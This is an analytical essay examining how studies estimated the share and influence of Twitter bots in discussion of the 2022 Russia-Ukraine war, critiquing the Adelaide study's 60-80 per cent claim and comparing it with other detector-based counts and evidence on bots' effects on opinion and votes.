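Smart and colleagues' preprint has no appendix, and its main text does not give the share of tweets that came from bots. Neither does the abstract of the version in the conference proceedings. The University of Adelaide repeated the claim in a second news item, *Bots Manipulate Public Opinion Russia* (2022), again without a source.

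The closest match to this claim in the preprint is a chart of the average bot score for each side on each day, which Smart and colleagues describe as a measure of the proportion of bot traffic. The averages range from 0.535 to 0.613. An average score is different from the share of traffic that comes from bots, and even read as percentages, these averages would give only 54 to 61 per cent, which barely reaches the bottom of the range in the press release.

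Watt sometimes applied the figure to accounts instead of tweets. In ThePrint's *60-80% of Twitter accounts posting on Russia-Ukraine war bots*, he says that 60 to 80 per cent of accounts using the hashtags were bots, "as determined using the Botometer", but the paper's own counts give 54 per cent of accounts.

The accounts that the study labelled as bots could have posted 60 to 80 per cent of the tweets if they tweeted more than the others. They made up 54 per cent of accounts, so each would have had to post an average of about 1.3 times as many tweets as the other accounts to produce 60 per cent of the total, and 3.4 times as many to produce 80 per cent. In *Red Bots Do It Better*, flagged accounts posted 1.65 times as many tweets as unflagged ones, a ratio that would give 66 per cent here. The press release may therefore be based on a calculation that the researchers didn't include in the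 preprint. The range might also be the lowest and highest share on different days.

Watt and Smart published the accounts' Botometer scores with the data, so they or other researchers should be able to settle the question. They should also report how much of the total comes from the busiest accounts. *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine* (2023) describes an openly automated parody account that tweeted an insult at Putin every minute in various languages. At that rate, an account would post about 20,000 tweets in two weeks. Accounts in the Adelaide data averaged fewer than three tweets each, so one such bot would post as many tweets as about 7,000 average accounts.

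Even a correct calculation would give only the share of tweets from accounts flagged under the highest-of-six rule, including any active supporters mistaken for bots.

Academic review of the paper gives the press release's figure little support, because reviewers assess what is in a manuscript, and the only bot share that can be calculated from the preprint's counts is 54 per cent of accounts. A social informatics conference accepted the paper as one of 22 full papers from 102 submissions. Reviewers and authors did not know one another's names, according to the conference proceedings, *Social Informatics* (Hopfgartner, Jaidka and colleagues, 2022).

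### "An anti-Russian bot army"

The claim lost its qualifications as it spread. Watt had been talking about tweets with the hashtags in the study. Protothema's headline, *Between 60 and 80 percent of tweets are pro-Ukraine bots* (2022), left out the hashtags and described all the bots as pro-Ukraine, although the article quotes Watt accurately.

Declassified Australia went much further, reporting in an article by the journalist Peter Cronau that as many as 80 per cent of tweets about the invasion in its early weeks were part of a covert propaganda campaign by fake automated accounts. Consortium News republished the article in November 2022 as *Researchers Find Massive Anti-Russian 'Bot Army'*.

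The article relies heavily on the finding that about 90 per cent of the discussion was pro-Ukraine. Smart and colleagues sorted accounts by the hashtags they used, and classed 90.16 per cent as pro-Ukraine, 6.80 per cent as pro-Russia and 3.04 per cent as balanced. These percentages include people as well as bots. It is unsurprising that most accounts using these hashtags supported Ukraine, since the discussion was largely in English and took place just after Russia had invaded.

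To show that bots were unusually common on Ukraine's side, the study would have to find a higher bot share there than on Russia's. The average CAPs of 0.42 and 0.43 suggest almost no difference. If the rule flagged 54 per cent of accounts on both sides, the sample would contain about 231,000 pro-Ukraine accounts labelled as bots and 17,000 pro-Russia ones. It would also contain about 197,000 pro-Ukraine accounts labelled as people and 15,000 pro-Russia ones. The "anti-Russian bot army" would then reflect the larger number of pro-Ukraine accounts in the sample, not a higher share of bots among them.

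The article also says that bots sent about 3.5 million tweets with #IStandWithUkraine in the first week. That seems to be the total for the hashtag, including tweets by people. If bots sent 60 to 80 per cent of those tweets, they sent 2.1 to 2.8 million, even on the press release's figures.

Cronau finds it suspicious that pro-Ukraine activity rose suddenly on 24 February, as though somebody had "flicked a switch". Russia invaded Ukraine that day, so people had good reason to start tweeting their support. Cronau also points out that some of the pro-Ukraine accounts labelled as bots were busiest between 6 pm and 9 pm in US time zones. This pattern could come from an American operation or from Americans using Twitter after work.

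The study also does not support calling the bots "covert". According to ThePrint, the most common type on both sides was the self-declared bot, which is open about being automated.

But most of these accounts probably had not declared themselves bots. Botometer's developers trained its classifier for self-declared bots on 698 accounts from the Botwiki catalogue. An account gets a high score for this type if it resembles those bots, whether or not its profile mentions automation. Researchers could test the label by checking how many of the profiles contain the word "bot". If few do, the label is little evidence of what these accounts are, and the case for treating them as bots is weaker.

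The study also can't identify who ran the accounts. Cronau quotes the researchers as saying that Russian authorities probably used the pro-Russian bots and that pro-Ukrainian authorities probably had those bots removed, but bot scores don't show who used the bots or who had them removed.

DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found signs that the pro-Russian hashtag's popularity was partly artificial, which it reported in *IStandWithPutin hashtag trends amid dubious amplification efforts* (2022). Timothy Graham, an Australian researcher, examined over 230,000 tweets with the same hashtag. ADM+S Centre's *Twitter is being manipulated with pro-Russia messaging* lists the three main clusters he found: a suspected network of Arabic-language bots, spammers exploiting a popular hashtag, and accounts from India that supported Putin and opposed the United States and NATO. Spammers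 have a commercial reason to use any trending hashtag, and the accounts in India may have belonged to people who meant what they wrote. A government could have been behind some of this activity, but a high bot score is not enough to show that.

In March 2022, Ukraine's security service offered more direct evidence of an operation. It reported raiding five "bot farms" inside the country, which it said ran 100,000 fake social media accounts to spread panic among Ukrainians, and published a photograph of equipment and SIM cards. Ukraine was a party to the war and had an interest in publicising such raids, but its claim concerns particular operators and machines. Cronau's article has no comparable evidence for a pro-Ukraine campaign. It quotes the head of US Cyber Command as saying that his organisation had carried out information operations in support of Ukraine, but does not link any of the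 accounts in the study to them.

### Whose words came first

Smart and colleagues mainly wanted to know how bots and people affected one another. They grouped accounts by the side they supported, such as pro-Russia, and by whether they were labelled as bots. They then estimated the information flow between groups, which measures how much one group's earlier words help to predict another's later words.

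Suppose that pro-Russia accounts start tweeting about secret laboratories in the morning, and pro-Ukraine accounts begin using the same words in the afternoon. Reading the morning's tweets would help someone predict the afternoon's, so information flows from the first group to the second. The flow is the same whether the second group believes the story or refutes it.

The largest outward flows came from pro-Russia accounts labelled as *not* bots, and went to several groups, including pro-Ukraine and balanced accounts. Watt says in the press release that pro-Russian people had the largest influence on discussions of the war, but that finding got much less attention than the share of bots. The finding may partly reflect the small size of the pro-Russia side, because a majority that wants to rebut a minority's claims will repeat many of the minority's words.

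On the pro-Ukraine side, the researchers found significant flows from accounts labelled as bots to accounts labelled as not bots, but no significant outward flows from the accounts labelled as not bots. This suggests that the accounts labelled as bots often used words before other supporters of Ukraine did. Both groups were already using pro-Ukraine hashtags, so the finding doesn't suggest that the accounts labelled as bots won anyone over.

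Labelling errors make these results harder to interpret. If many of the accounts labelled as bots belonged to people, the flow on Ukraine's side may have gone from keen supporters who tweet all day to others who tweet occasionally. News can also create a flow between groups that never read each other's tweets. If both groups react to the same report but one reacts sooner, its tweets will help to predict the other's.

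### Bot activity and frightened language

The claim that bots increased fear comes from a different method, the Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Here, one series measures bot activity and the other measures how often tweets use words from a given category. The researchers' angst category included "shame", "terrorist", "threat" and "panic".

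The test compares two forecasts. Using only the previous hour for simplicity, they are:

angst now = *a* + *b* × (angst an hour ago)

angst now = *a* + *b* × (angst an hour ago) + *c* × (bot activity an hour ago)

A computer fits the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* to the data separately for each forecast. If the second forecast is better by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, researchers say that bot activity "Granger-causes" angst. Despite its name, the test shows only that bot activity came first and helped predict angst.

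Smart and colleagues found that bot activity helped to predict angst words (*p* = 0.000245) and words about work and governance (*p* = 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁸). The *p*-value is the probability of an improvement in prediction at least this large if past bot activity were of no use. Testing many categories of words will produce some low *p*-values by chance, but the result for angst would remain significant at the usual 5 per cent level after a correction for 200 tests, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. A low *p*-value doesn't mean that the effect was large, and the abstract doesn't report its size.

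According to the abstract, bot activity "drives" the increase in angst, but an outside event could produce the same pattern even if bots had no effect on people. If a city fell at noon, for example, automated accounts might post the news within minutes, while people might spend an hour reading about it before writing that they were frightened. Bot activity at noon would then predict fear at one o'clock, although people would have been just as frightened without the bots.

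ThePrint reports that bot activity jumped on 2 March, when Russia captured Kherson, and again on 4 March. In its second news item, the University of Adelaide suggests that someone probably created the first spike to build support for the capture. But #IStandWithPutin and #IStandWithRussia were trending at the same time, which may have attracted spammers and automated accounts with no interest in Kherson, and people were also reacting to the news.

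The result for sentiment, or how positive or negative the wording was, fits this explanation. Bot activity helped to predict the sentiment of accounts labelled as not bots (*p* = 0.000376), and that sentiment also helped to predict bot activity. Bots and people may have influenced each other, or both may have responded to the war at different speeds. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may explain the relationships they found.

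Researchers could make the test more informative by adding a third series, such as the hourly number of news reports about the fighting. If bot activity no longer improved the forecast, the news would be the more likely explanation. If it still did, the case for an effect of bots would be somewhat stronger, although a count of news reports would miss some of what people heard from friends, television and other websites.

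### From word counts to decisions to flee

The study's most serious suggestion is that bots may have influenced people's decisions about whether to flee their homes. The researchers based this on finding that bot activity was associated with increases in both words about angst and words about motion, such as "moving", "go", "going" and "leave".

Words like these have many uses in tweets about a war. "Russian troops are moving towards Kyiv", "Putin must go" and "Leave Ukraine alone" would all add to the count, though none is about deciding to leave home. The researchers would need to read a sample of the tweets to find out how many were about fleeing.

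Even if the tweets were about fleeing, they wouldn't show that bots had caused anyone to leave. Large numbers of people were leaving Ukraine during those two weeks because of the invasion, and Twitter users around the world were discussing it. More people fleeing would lead to more tweets about fleeing, whether or not any refugees had seen the hashtags.

The data also largely leaves out the people deciding whether to flee. The researchers scored only accounts that had posted in English, and they didn't know where those accounts were. Some Ukrainians tweet in English, but a campaign to frighten people out of Kharkiv would more naturally use Ukrainian or Russian.

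When ThePrint asked about this, Watt was more careful. He said the researchers could not tell where any influence was taking place, and could conclude only that bots were increasing *discussion* of moving, fleeing or staying. In the press release, he had said that bots affected discussions about people's decision "to flee or stay in Ukraine", although the data can't identify the country. Declassified Australia then reported that the researchers thought the effect may well have been to make Ukrainians flee their homes, even outside the conflict zones.

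To test that claim, researchers would need to ask displaced people what they had seen before they left, and compare those who had seen the posts with neighbours who had faced the same shelling without seeing them. If the two groups were otherwise alike and those who had seen the posts left sooner, that would be some evidence that the posts had an effect.

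## Why other counts of bots in the Ukraine war discussion differ

Other researchers found much lower bot shares in the war discussion than the Adelaide study's 54 per cent of accounts. Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2022), in *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, estimated that about 20 per cent of the accounts spreading pro-Russian slogans were bots. Taban and Gür (2024), in *Social Media as an Agent of Influence*, give about 16 per cent for Russian-language tweets from the first eight days of the invasion. Zia and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine*, scored only new accounts, and which side had more bots depended on their threshold.

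| | Geissler and colleagues | Zia and colleagues | Taban and Gür |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | four pro-Russian slogans | two pro-Russian slogans, one pro-Ukrainian | Russian words such as "Ukraine", "NATO" and "war", and two pro-Russian slogans |
| Dates in 2022 | 1 February to 31 July | 21 February to 10 March | 24 February to 3 March |
| Language | 81% English | mainly English | Russian |
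| Accounts | 132,131 | about 21,000 new ones, out of some 419,000 | 183,287 |
| Detector | Botometer | Botometer | tweetbotornot2 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unit | accounts | tweets | accounts |
| Accounts without a score | 37.5% | not reported | 16.8% |
| Bot share | 20.28% | shown only in a chart | 15.93% |

The estimates from the Adelaide study and from Geissler and colleagues probably differ largely because they used different scoring rules. Both ran Botometer on accounts that used slogans such as #IStandWithPutin, but the Adelaide study used the highest of six scores and a lower threshold for calling an account a bot. How the studies treated accounts that had disappeared matters almost as much.

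### Accounts that no detector could score

Geissler and colleagues started from #IStandWithRussia and read 1,000 tweets to find three similar hashtags. They then dropped tweets that also contained an anti-Russian hashtag, such as #StopRussia, and tweets from 44 Western news outlets. That left 349,455 tweets. The dataset nominally covers six months, but two-thirds of the tweets date from 2 to 4 March.

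Botometer returned scores for 82,604 of the accounts. Geissler and colleagues attribute the missing scores to Twitter's moderation, though some owners may have deleted their accounts or made them private. The researchers excluded the unscored accounts, so the 20.28 per cent classified as bots is a share of the scored accounts, or about 16,750.

Taban and Gür did the opposite. Their detector, a free program that uses profiles, tweets and the time between tweets, flagged only 1,658 accounts. Another 30,873 had no score because they had become unavailable, and Taban and Gür counted all of these as bots. The choice of rule changes both studies' results greatly:

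| Treatment of accounts without a score | Geissler and colleagues | Taban and Gür |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as people | 12.7% | 0.9% |
| Leave them out | 20.3% | 1.1% |
| Count them as bots | 50.2% | 17.7% |

The last figure should match Taban and Gür's published 15.93 per cent of users, but it doesn't. They seem to have printed the share of tweets by mistake, since they attribute 141,683 of the 889,193 tweets to bots, which is 15.93 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper they give the share of tweets as 8.81 per cent, which they calculated before averaging each user's scores over three days of testing.

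Whichever figure is used, about 95 per cent of the "bots" are accounts that no detector examined, and many could have belonged to people. Russia blocked Twitter on 4 March and began punishing people for spreading what it called false news about its army, so Russian speakers who had tweeted about the war had good reason to delete or hide their accounts.

Taban and Gür conclude that Russia blocked Twitter because the site removed bots too quickly for Russia to exploit it, but the dates don't fit. They collected the tweets on 8 April and scored the accounts between 12 and 28 April, so the 30,873 accounts disappeared more than a month after the block. Accounts Twitter suspended in the first eight days would probably have been missing from the data.

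Not all the flagged accounts supported Russia. Some belonged to news outlets, and one of the paper's example tweets is a request to Ukraine for liberation from "the fascist Putlerite yoke".

### Two detectors with almost the same total

Geissler and colleagues checked Botometer's result by running Bot Sentinel, which requires at least ten tweets per account, on the 2,661 accounts that had enough. Botometer flagged 25.29 per cent of these accounts and Bot Sentinel flagged 26.53 per cent. The researchers took the similar results as a sign that Botometer had measured the share of bots accurately.

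Two tools can flag the same number of accounts without flagging any of the same ones. The paper doesn't include a table comparing the tools' labels, which would show how many accounts both flagged, but it reports that they gave the same label to 61.93 per cent of accounts, which is enough to reconstruct the table.

Botometer flagged 673 accounts and Bot Sentinel 706, and they disagreed about 1,013. If both flagged *x* accounts, then Botometer alone flagged 673 − *x* and Bot Sentinel alone flagged 706 − *x*, so:

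(673 − *x*) + (706 − *x*) = 1,013

This gives *x* = 183, and the rest of the table follows:

| | Bot Sentinel flagged | Bot Sentinel did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer flagged | 183 | 490 | 673 |
| Botometer did not flag | 523 | 1,465 | 1,988 |
| Total | 706 | 1,955 | 2,661 |

If the two tools' results were unrelated, both would flag about 179 of the same accounts by chance (673 × 706 / 2,661). They both flagged 183. Bot Sentinel flagged 27 per cent of the accounts that Botometer flagged and 26 per cent of those it didn't. Cohen's kappa is about 0.01.

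Geissler and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the tools' different definitions, since Bot Sentinel also flags trolls and other accounts that behave badly. They may be right, but then Bot Sentinel's total measures something different and can't confirm Botometer's. If the tools were meant to detect the same thing, at least one of them was very inaccurate on these accounts.

In the paper, India, South Africa and the United States remained the bots' main targets when Bot Sentinel labelled the accounts. Many of the accounts in the data were in these countries, so a tool that flagged accounts at random could have produced a similar list.

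### What the flagged pro-Russian accounts did

According to Geissler and colleagues, bots played a "disproportionate role" in spreading pro-Russian messages. The accounts they labelled as bots, 20.28 per cent of those scored, posted 20.82 per cent of the original tweets and 25.72 per cent of the retweets. These accounts therefore wrote about as many original tweets on average as accounts labelled human, but retweeted about 1.4 times as often.

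The accounts labelled bots mostly retweeted accounts labelled human, which rarely retweeted them. They also retweeted one another quickly, which could be a sign of coordination. But Botometer's scores depend partly on retweeting, so some of these accounts may belong to people who retweet a lot.

The paper's estimate of 14.4 million users reached is the number who followed at least one account that posted the messages. This is a potential audience, since people don't see every tweet from the accounts they follow.

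Geissler and colleagues conclude that there was a Russian propaganda campaign, aimed especially at countries that abstained on the UN General Assembly's 2 March resolution deploring the invasion. On average, they labelled 20.3 per cent of accounts in those countries as bots, compared with 16.6 per cent in countries that voted for the resolution and 14.9 per cent in those that voted against.

Individual countries fit this pattern poorly. The bot share was 24.2 per cent in India and 10.2 per cent in South Africa, which both abstained, and 23.9 per cent in the United States, which voted in favour. Among accounts that supported Ukraine, the shares in India and South Africa were higher, at 28.57 and 16.67 per cent. Those two percentages equal two-sevenths and one-sixth, so they may come from only a few accounts, but they do not support the idea that bots in these countries favoured Russia.

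The timing is also ambiguous. Pro-Russian tweets peaked at 103,772 on 3 March, compared with 64,738 on the day of the vote. A campaign to influence the vote would have needed to peak earlier, while people reacting to the news could easily have produced this pattern. A campaign to justify the abstentions afterwards is also possible, but the bot scores can't distinguish it from ordinary support for Russia.

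### New accounts and the two sides

Zia and colleagues suspected that operators had created accounts for the war, so they checked when accounts had joined. Of the 120,370 accounts that used #IStandWithPutin or #IStandWithRussia, 9,008 (7.5 per cent) joined in 2022, compared with 11,854 (4 per cent) of the 298,867 that used #IStandWithUkraine. Across both groups, 132 per cent more accounts joined in the week after the invasion than in the week before. New accounts in the pro-Russian group peaked again on the day of the UN session.

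They ran Botometer only on these new accounts, so their results leave out about 95 per cent of the accounts that used the slogans. Likely bots posted a larger share of the pro-Russian tweets than of the pro-Ukrainian ones with a threshold of 0.5, but a smaller share with a threshold of 0.7. The order reversed because many pro-Russian tweets came from accounts that scored around 0.6, while more of the pro-Ukrainian tweets came from accounts that scored around 0.85.

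Zia and colleagues suggest that the pro-Russian bots may have been more sophisticated. Alternatively, many accounts scoring around 0.6 may have belonged to people who had just joined. The pro-Ukrainian result also depends partly on the parody bot that insulted Putin every minute. At that rate, it would post 1,440 tweets in one day, nearly 6 per cent of the 25,284 that all the new pro-Ukrainian accounts posted.

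Gallwitz and Kreil's tests suggest that Botometer tends to mistake new accounts for bots. Geissler and colleagues report a peak in newly created bots at the start of the invasion, but some of these accounts may have belonged to new human users.

The same bias against new accounts may explain part of the gap in Geissler and colleagues' data, where 20.28 per cent of pro-Russian accounts and 14.25 per cent of pro-Ukrainian ones were classed as bots. It would explain at most 3.5 of the 6 percentage points if Botometer flagged every new account and the proportions of new accounts were similar to those that Zia and colleagues found.

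Hashtags are an unreliable guide to which side an account supports. Zia and colleagues found a large group of accounts that used the pro-Russian hashtags to condemn Russia, including one whose tweet calling Putin's supporters fascists got 4,064 retweets. The filter used by Geissler and colleagues would remove such a tweet only if it also contained an anti-Russian hashtag. Geissler and colleagues asked online workers to judge 100 tweets from the pro-Russian collection, half of which the filter had removed. Agreement (kappa) between the workers' majority view and the filter was only 0.36, but rose to 0.70 when tweets the workers found neutral or unclear were excluded.

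Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, measured the wave of new accounts without using a bot detector. They collected 230 million tweets about the war by 15 million accounts, from 22 February to 28 April. Of these accounts, 863,017 (5.75 per cent) had joined during the collection period, and sign-ups peaked at the time of the invasion.

By 23 May, Twitter had suspended 14 per cent of the new accounts but only about 1.2 per cent of the older ones. The suspended new accounts lasted a median of one day. New accounts were much more likely to break Twitter's rules, or at least to be caught, though most were not suspended. Another peak in new accounts came around 26 April, when Elon Musk's deal to buy Twitter was in the news. Business news can also produce a sudden rise in registrations, so such a rise is weak evidence of an operation linked to the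 war.

### Why Twitter suspended accounts

Reading what suspended accounts posted is an easier way to test whether they were political bots. Shevtsov, Kontogiorgakis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Russo-Ukrainian War*, using 107.7 million tweets from 9.8 million users. (Shevtsov also led the work on the detector BotArtist.) The researchers checked every day which accounts Twitter had suspended, and found 433,466, or 4.4 per cent of the users.

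These accounts had posted 4.8 million tweets in the collection. A language model converted each tweet into a list of numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings had similar lists even if they were in different languages. A program then sorted them into 48,486 clusters, and the researchers identified the most popular topics by hand:

| Topic | Tweets | Share of suspended accounts' tweets |
|---|---|---|
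| Cryptocurrency, digital collectibles and giveaways | 165,226 | 3.4% |
| Identical messages that mention celebrities | 71,931 | 1.5% |
| Spam and advertising | 64,699 | 1.3% |
| Military intelligence | 59,367 | 1.2% |
| Support for Ukraine | 34,952 | 0.7% |

Cryptocurrency promotions were the largest topic. One typical tweet offered $1,000 to people who retweeted it and tagged three friends. It included hashtags such as #StopRussia and #PrayingForUkraine to attract attention. Others asked for donations to Ukraine in Bitcoin. The researchers traced 23 digital wallets, some of which appeared in tweets supporting Russia as well as Ukraine. The wallets received only 16 payments, worth a few thousand dollars at most.

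The study shows that many of the suspended accounts had no political purpose, but not that most were scammers, because the five topics cover only about 8 per cent of the accounts' tweets.

Even the political topics aren't clear evidence of bots. Shevtsov and colleagues compare the identical messages to the output of a botnet, but their example is a request for weapons and an airlift for Ukraine, which volunteers could have copied from one another. Shevtsov and colleagues also mention that Twitter suspended some people who were sharing open-source footage of the war, then said this was a mistake and restored their accounts.

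Few accounts seem to have been suspended for toxic language, since the researchers classed only 2.1 per cent of the tweets as toxic. Account age was among the best predictors of suspension. Suspended accounts were mostly new and posted a lot in a short time, which is typical of bots but also of spammers who post by hand.

Pierri and colleagues likewise found cryptocurrency hashtags such as #babydoge and #shibainu among suspended accounts. Two people labelled samples of tweets without knowing which accounts had posted them, and they labelled tweets from suspended accounts as spam or abuse more often. Twitter didn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions, which can include hate speech, impersonation and promoting violence.

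The suspended accounts also replied more and retweeted less than active ones, while the accounts Geissler and colleagues flagged retweeted more than the others. The two groups come from different collections, but the contrast is another reason not to use suspension as a substitute for a bot label.

A count of political bots based on suspensions would therefore include many scammers and spammers, and missing accounts are even weaker evidence of bots. Nobody knows what fraction of Taban and Gür's missing accounts were bots, but if it was a quarter, their bot share would be about 5 per cent instead of 17.7.

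### Comparisons with other discussions

*Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a paper on the moderation of misinformation about the war, cites two further counts. One study labelled 23.14 per cent of accounts in a general war dataset as bots. Another used Botometer on accounts that commented on Italian politicians' posts after the invasion, and classed about 12 per cent as bots. The share was highest, at 15.08 per cent, among commenters on Giorgia Meloni's posts. Because the second study covered only the audiences of Italian politicians, its figure can't be used to confirm or contradict one for people tweeting war slogans in English.

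In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) ran a detector called BotHunter on about 200 million users who had tweeted about seven events. These included the pandemic, elections in several countries and two superhero films, but not the war in Ukraine. On average, it classified about 20 per cent of users as bots, rising to 43 per cent for the 2020 US election.

Ng and Carley propose 20 per cent as a baseline, and say that a higher share suggests bot operators have taken an interest in an event. Geissler and colleagues' figure for pro-Russian accounts is almost exactly 20 per cent, but this does not show that bot activity was normal, because the baseline comes from BotHunter and the war figure from Botometer, with over a third of the accounts missing. A baseline is useful only if researchers use the same detector and threshold for both figures and treat missing accounts the same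 way.

The baseline also includes harmless bots. Ng and Carley define a bot by its automation, whatever its purpose, and mention one in their data that posted public health information about the coronavirus.

### Finding out who ran the accounts

None of these studies can identify an operator from public data. Investigators with legal powers can follow registrations, payments and email records instead.

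On 9 July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian bot farm. According to the affidavits, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led the development of software that created false profiles and posted from them. In early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and financial support, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private organisation whose members had access to the bot farm.

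The operators used the two domains to run their own email servers, which gave them addresses for registering the accounts. They also used AI to create the profiles, and presented many of the account holders as Americans. In late 2023, one account, supposedly run by a Minneapolis resident, posted a video of Putin saying that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania had been gifts from Russian forces. Another account sent a candidate for US federal office a video of Putin justifying the war.

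This evidence links particular accounts to named institutions, a funding source and a purpose, none of which a bot detector can establish. It comes from affidavits, so no defendant had challenged it in court when the department announced it, but its claims are specific enough for a court to test.

The case doesn't show who was behind the pro-Russian hashtags of March 2022. The developers began buying infrastructure for the bot farm only in April of that year, and the posts that the department describes date from October and November 2023. As with the takedown in Ecuador, the list of accounts isn't enough to calculate a bot share.

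The accounts would still be useful for testing detectors such as Botometer or BotArtist. Researchers could run each tool on the accounts' saved profiles and tweets and measure what fraction it flags as bots. X has suspended the accounts, so outside researchers would need X or the investigators to release the data.

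## From bot presence to influence on opinion

Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on how far bots' posts spread, but much less on whether those posts changed what anyone thought or did. The best evidence on effects comes from studies of troll accounts, not bots.

### What bots add to the spread of posts

On Twitter, bots address people far more often than people address bots. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research, reports that 76 per cent of interactions were between people, 19 per cent went from bots to people, 3 per cent went from people to bots, and 2 per cent were between bots. People can read a post without responding to it, so these figures don't measure how many people see bots' posts. The review also says that bots significantly influence public opinion and elections, but counts of interactions can't establish that.

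Bots may have more influence at particular moments. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao and colleagues found that bots were especially active just after an unreliable article appeared, before it went viral. The bots also mentioned and replied to users with many followers, presumably to get one of them to share the article. People did retweet bots that posted such links, so at least some of the bots' posts reached human users.

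The early tweets may have helped the articles go viral, or the bots may have posted everything that certain websites published, including the many articles that nobody else shared. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to compare articles that bots tweeted early with similar articles that bots did not tweet.

A 2018 study by Vosoughi and colleagues compared the spread of true and false news. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, summarise it as finding that bots sped up both kinds of story, and that people were more likely than bots to spread the false ones. False news still travelled further than true news after Vosoughi and colleagues removed the bots from their data. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' results. Bots can give unreliable articles a large push, but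 if they give reliable ones a similar push, they don't explain why falsehoods do better.

González-Bailón and De Domenico studied two political conflicts, the Yellow Vests protests in France in late 2018 and the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017. They collected tweets by about 880,000 accounts for the protests and 630,000 for the referendum. Their detector classed roughly four in ten accounts as bot-like and unverified. Under 1 per cent looked automated but belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures that Twitter had verified. The researchers call this group "media".

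The researchers counted how often others retweeted each group. To estimate what chance alone would produce, they randomly shuffled the three labels among the accounts, keeping the retweet network unchanged, and counted again. The media accounts received many more retweets than in the shuffled versions. The unverified bots retweeted others more than chance would predict, but did not receive a matching number of retweets. After the researchers adjusted for followers and activity, bots were only slightly more central in the network than people.

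González-Bailón and De Domenico also checked whether bots distorted which news outlets got attention. The outlets with the largest web audiences were not the most retweeted during the two conflicts. Outlets that did unusually well on Twitter were retweeted by more bots, but also by more people. When the researchers counted bots as a fraction of each outlet's retweeters, the connection disappeared. Many people were still exposed to the bots' posts, because bots and people formed clear communities that exchanged information.

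In October 2020, Chileans voted on whether to replace their constitution. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022) applied strict criteria and found few bots in the Twitter discussion. These bots posted the same kind of content as ordinary accounts but held different positions in the network. They dominated some communities, which had many incoming links. Bots that supported keeping the old constitution formed large communities, while those on the other side were scattered among ordinary users. The paper suggests that such small groups of bots may influence what people discuss. The side with the large bot communities won only about 22 per cent of the vote. Its bots may still have gained it some votes, but their prominence in the network doesn't show that they did.

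All four studies depend on a bot detector, including the one by Vosoughi and colleagues, who had to identify bots to remove them. Detection errors matter most for comparisons between bots and people. If many of the accounts that González-Bailón and De Domenico classed as bots belonged to people, the two groups would look alike however real bots behaved. Their contrast between media accounts and everyone else is less affected by these errors, because it relies largely on Twitter's verification, and unverified accounts were retweeted less whether they were classed as bots or people.

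### Estimates for the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election

*Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2021) gives the boldest figures for bots' effect on votes. It estimates that bots could account for 1.12 percentage points of the Leave vote in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership and 3.62 points of the vote in that year's US presidential election.

These economists wrote their own rules for finding bots. They flagged an account on any day when it tweeted unusually often, posted at least five times between midnight and 6 am, or repeated the same message at least three times. A fourth rule caught very active accounts created shortly before the vote. They counted an account as a bot if it was flagged on more than half of its days in the data. By these rules, about 0.2 per cent of accounts in each country were bots, and they wrote around a tenth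 of the tweets.

Some of the checks on these labels are informative. On 11 June 2016, when England and Wales both played in football's European Championship, people's tweets about Brexit fell sharply during the matches, while the flagged accounts tweeted as usual. About half of the flagged accounts later disappeared, compared with a fifth of the others. The labels also agreed with Botometer's for 90 per cent of accounts, but this is weaker evidence. The rule flagged only one account in 400, so it would agree that often with any detector that flagged about 10 per cent, even if the two flagged none of the same accounts.

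Gorodnichenko and colleagues then divided the campaigns into ten-minute intervals and checked whether a burst of bot tweets was followed by more tweets from people. Each extra tweet by a pro-Leave bot was followed by about two extra tweets from Leave supporters, compared with about 0.7 for bots and supporters on the Remain side. People barely responded to bots on the opposing side, and most of the response was over within a few hours.

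To get from tweets to votes, they estimated how much people would have tweeted for each side if there had been no bursts of bot activity. They multiplied the difference by the relationship between tweets and votes across British regions and American states:

| | Leave | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tweets, day before the vote | 62.76% | 48.09% |
| Estimated share without bots | 60.69% | 54.13% |
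| Difference | +2.07 points | −6.04 points |
| Vote share per point of tweets | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Implied change in vote share | +1.12 points | −3.62 points |

In this calculation, Trump would have won by more without bots, contrary to the popular story, because pro-Clinton tweets surged in the last days of the campaign. In Britain, Leave won 51.9 per cent of the vote, and would still have won with 50.8 per cent without the 1.12 points attributed to bots, although Gorodnichenko and colleagues write that the difference could have been large enough to influence the outcome.

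The last step, from tweets to votes, is the weakest. Regions with more Leave supporters had more pro-Leave tweets and more Leave votes because both came from the same people. That doesn't mean an extra tweet produces extra votes. If a bot provokes a committed Leave supporter into tweeting twice more, the share of pro-Leave tweets rises but the vote doesn't change. Gorodnichenko and colleagues say that the relationship isn't causal and that they use it only for prediction.

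The British estimate is also imprecise. The slope in the chart of the 12 British regions is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.50. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, so the 1.12 points could be anything from a loss of about 1 point for Leave to a gain of about 3, even without allowing for errors in the earlier steps. The American slope is more precise, at 0.60 with a standard error of 0.19.

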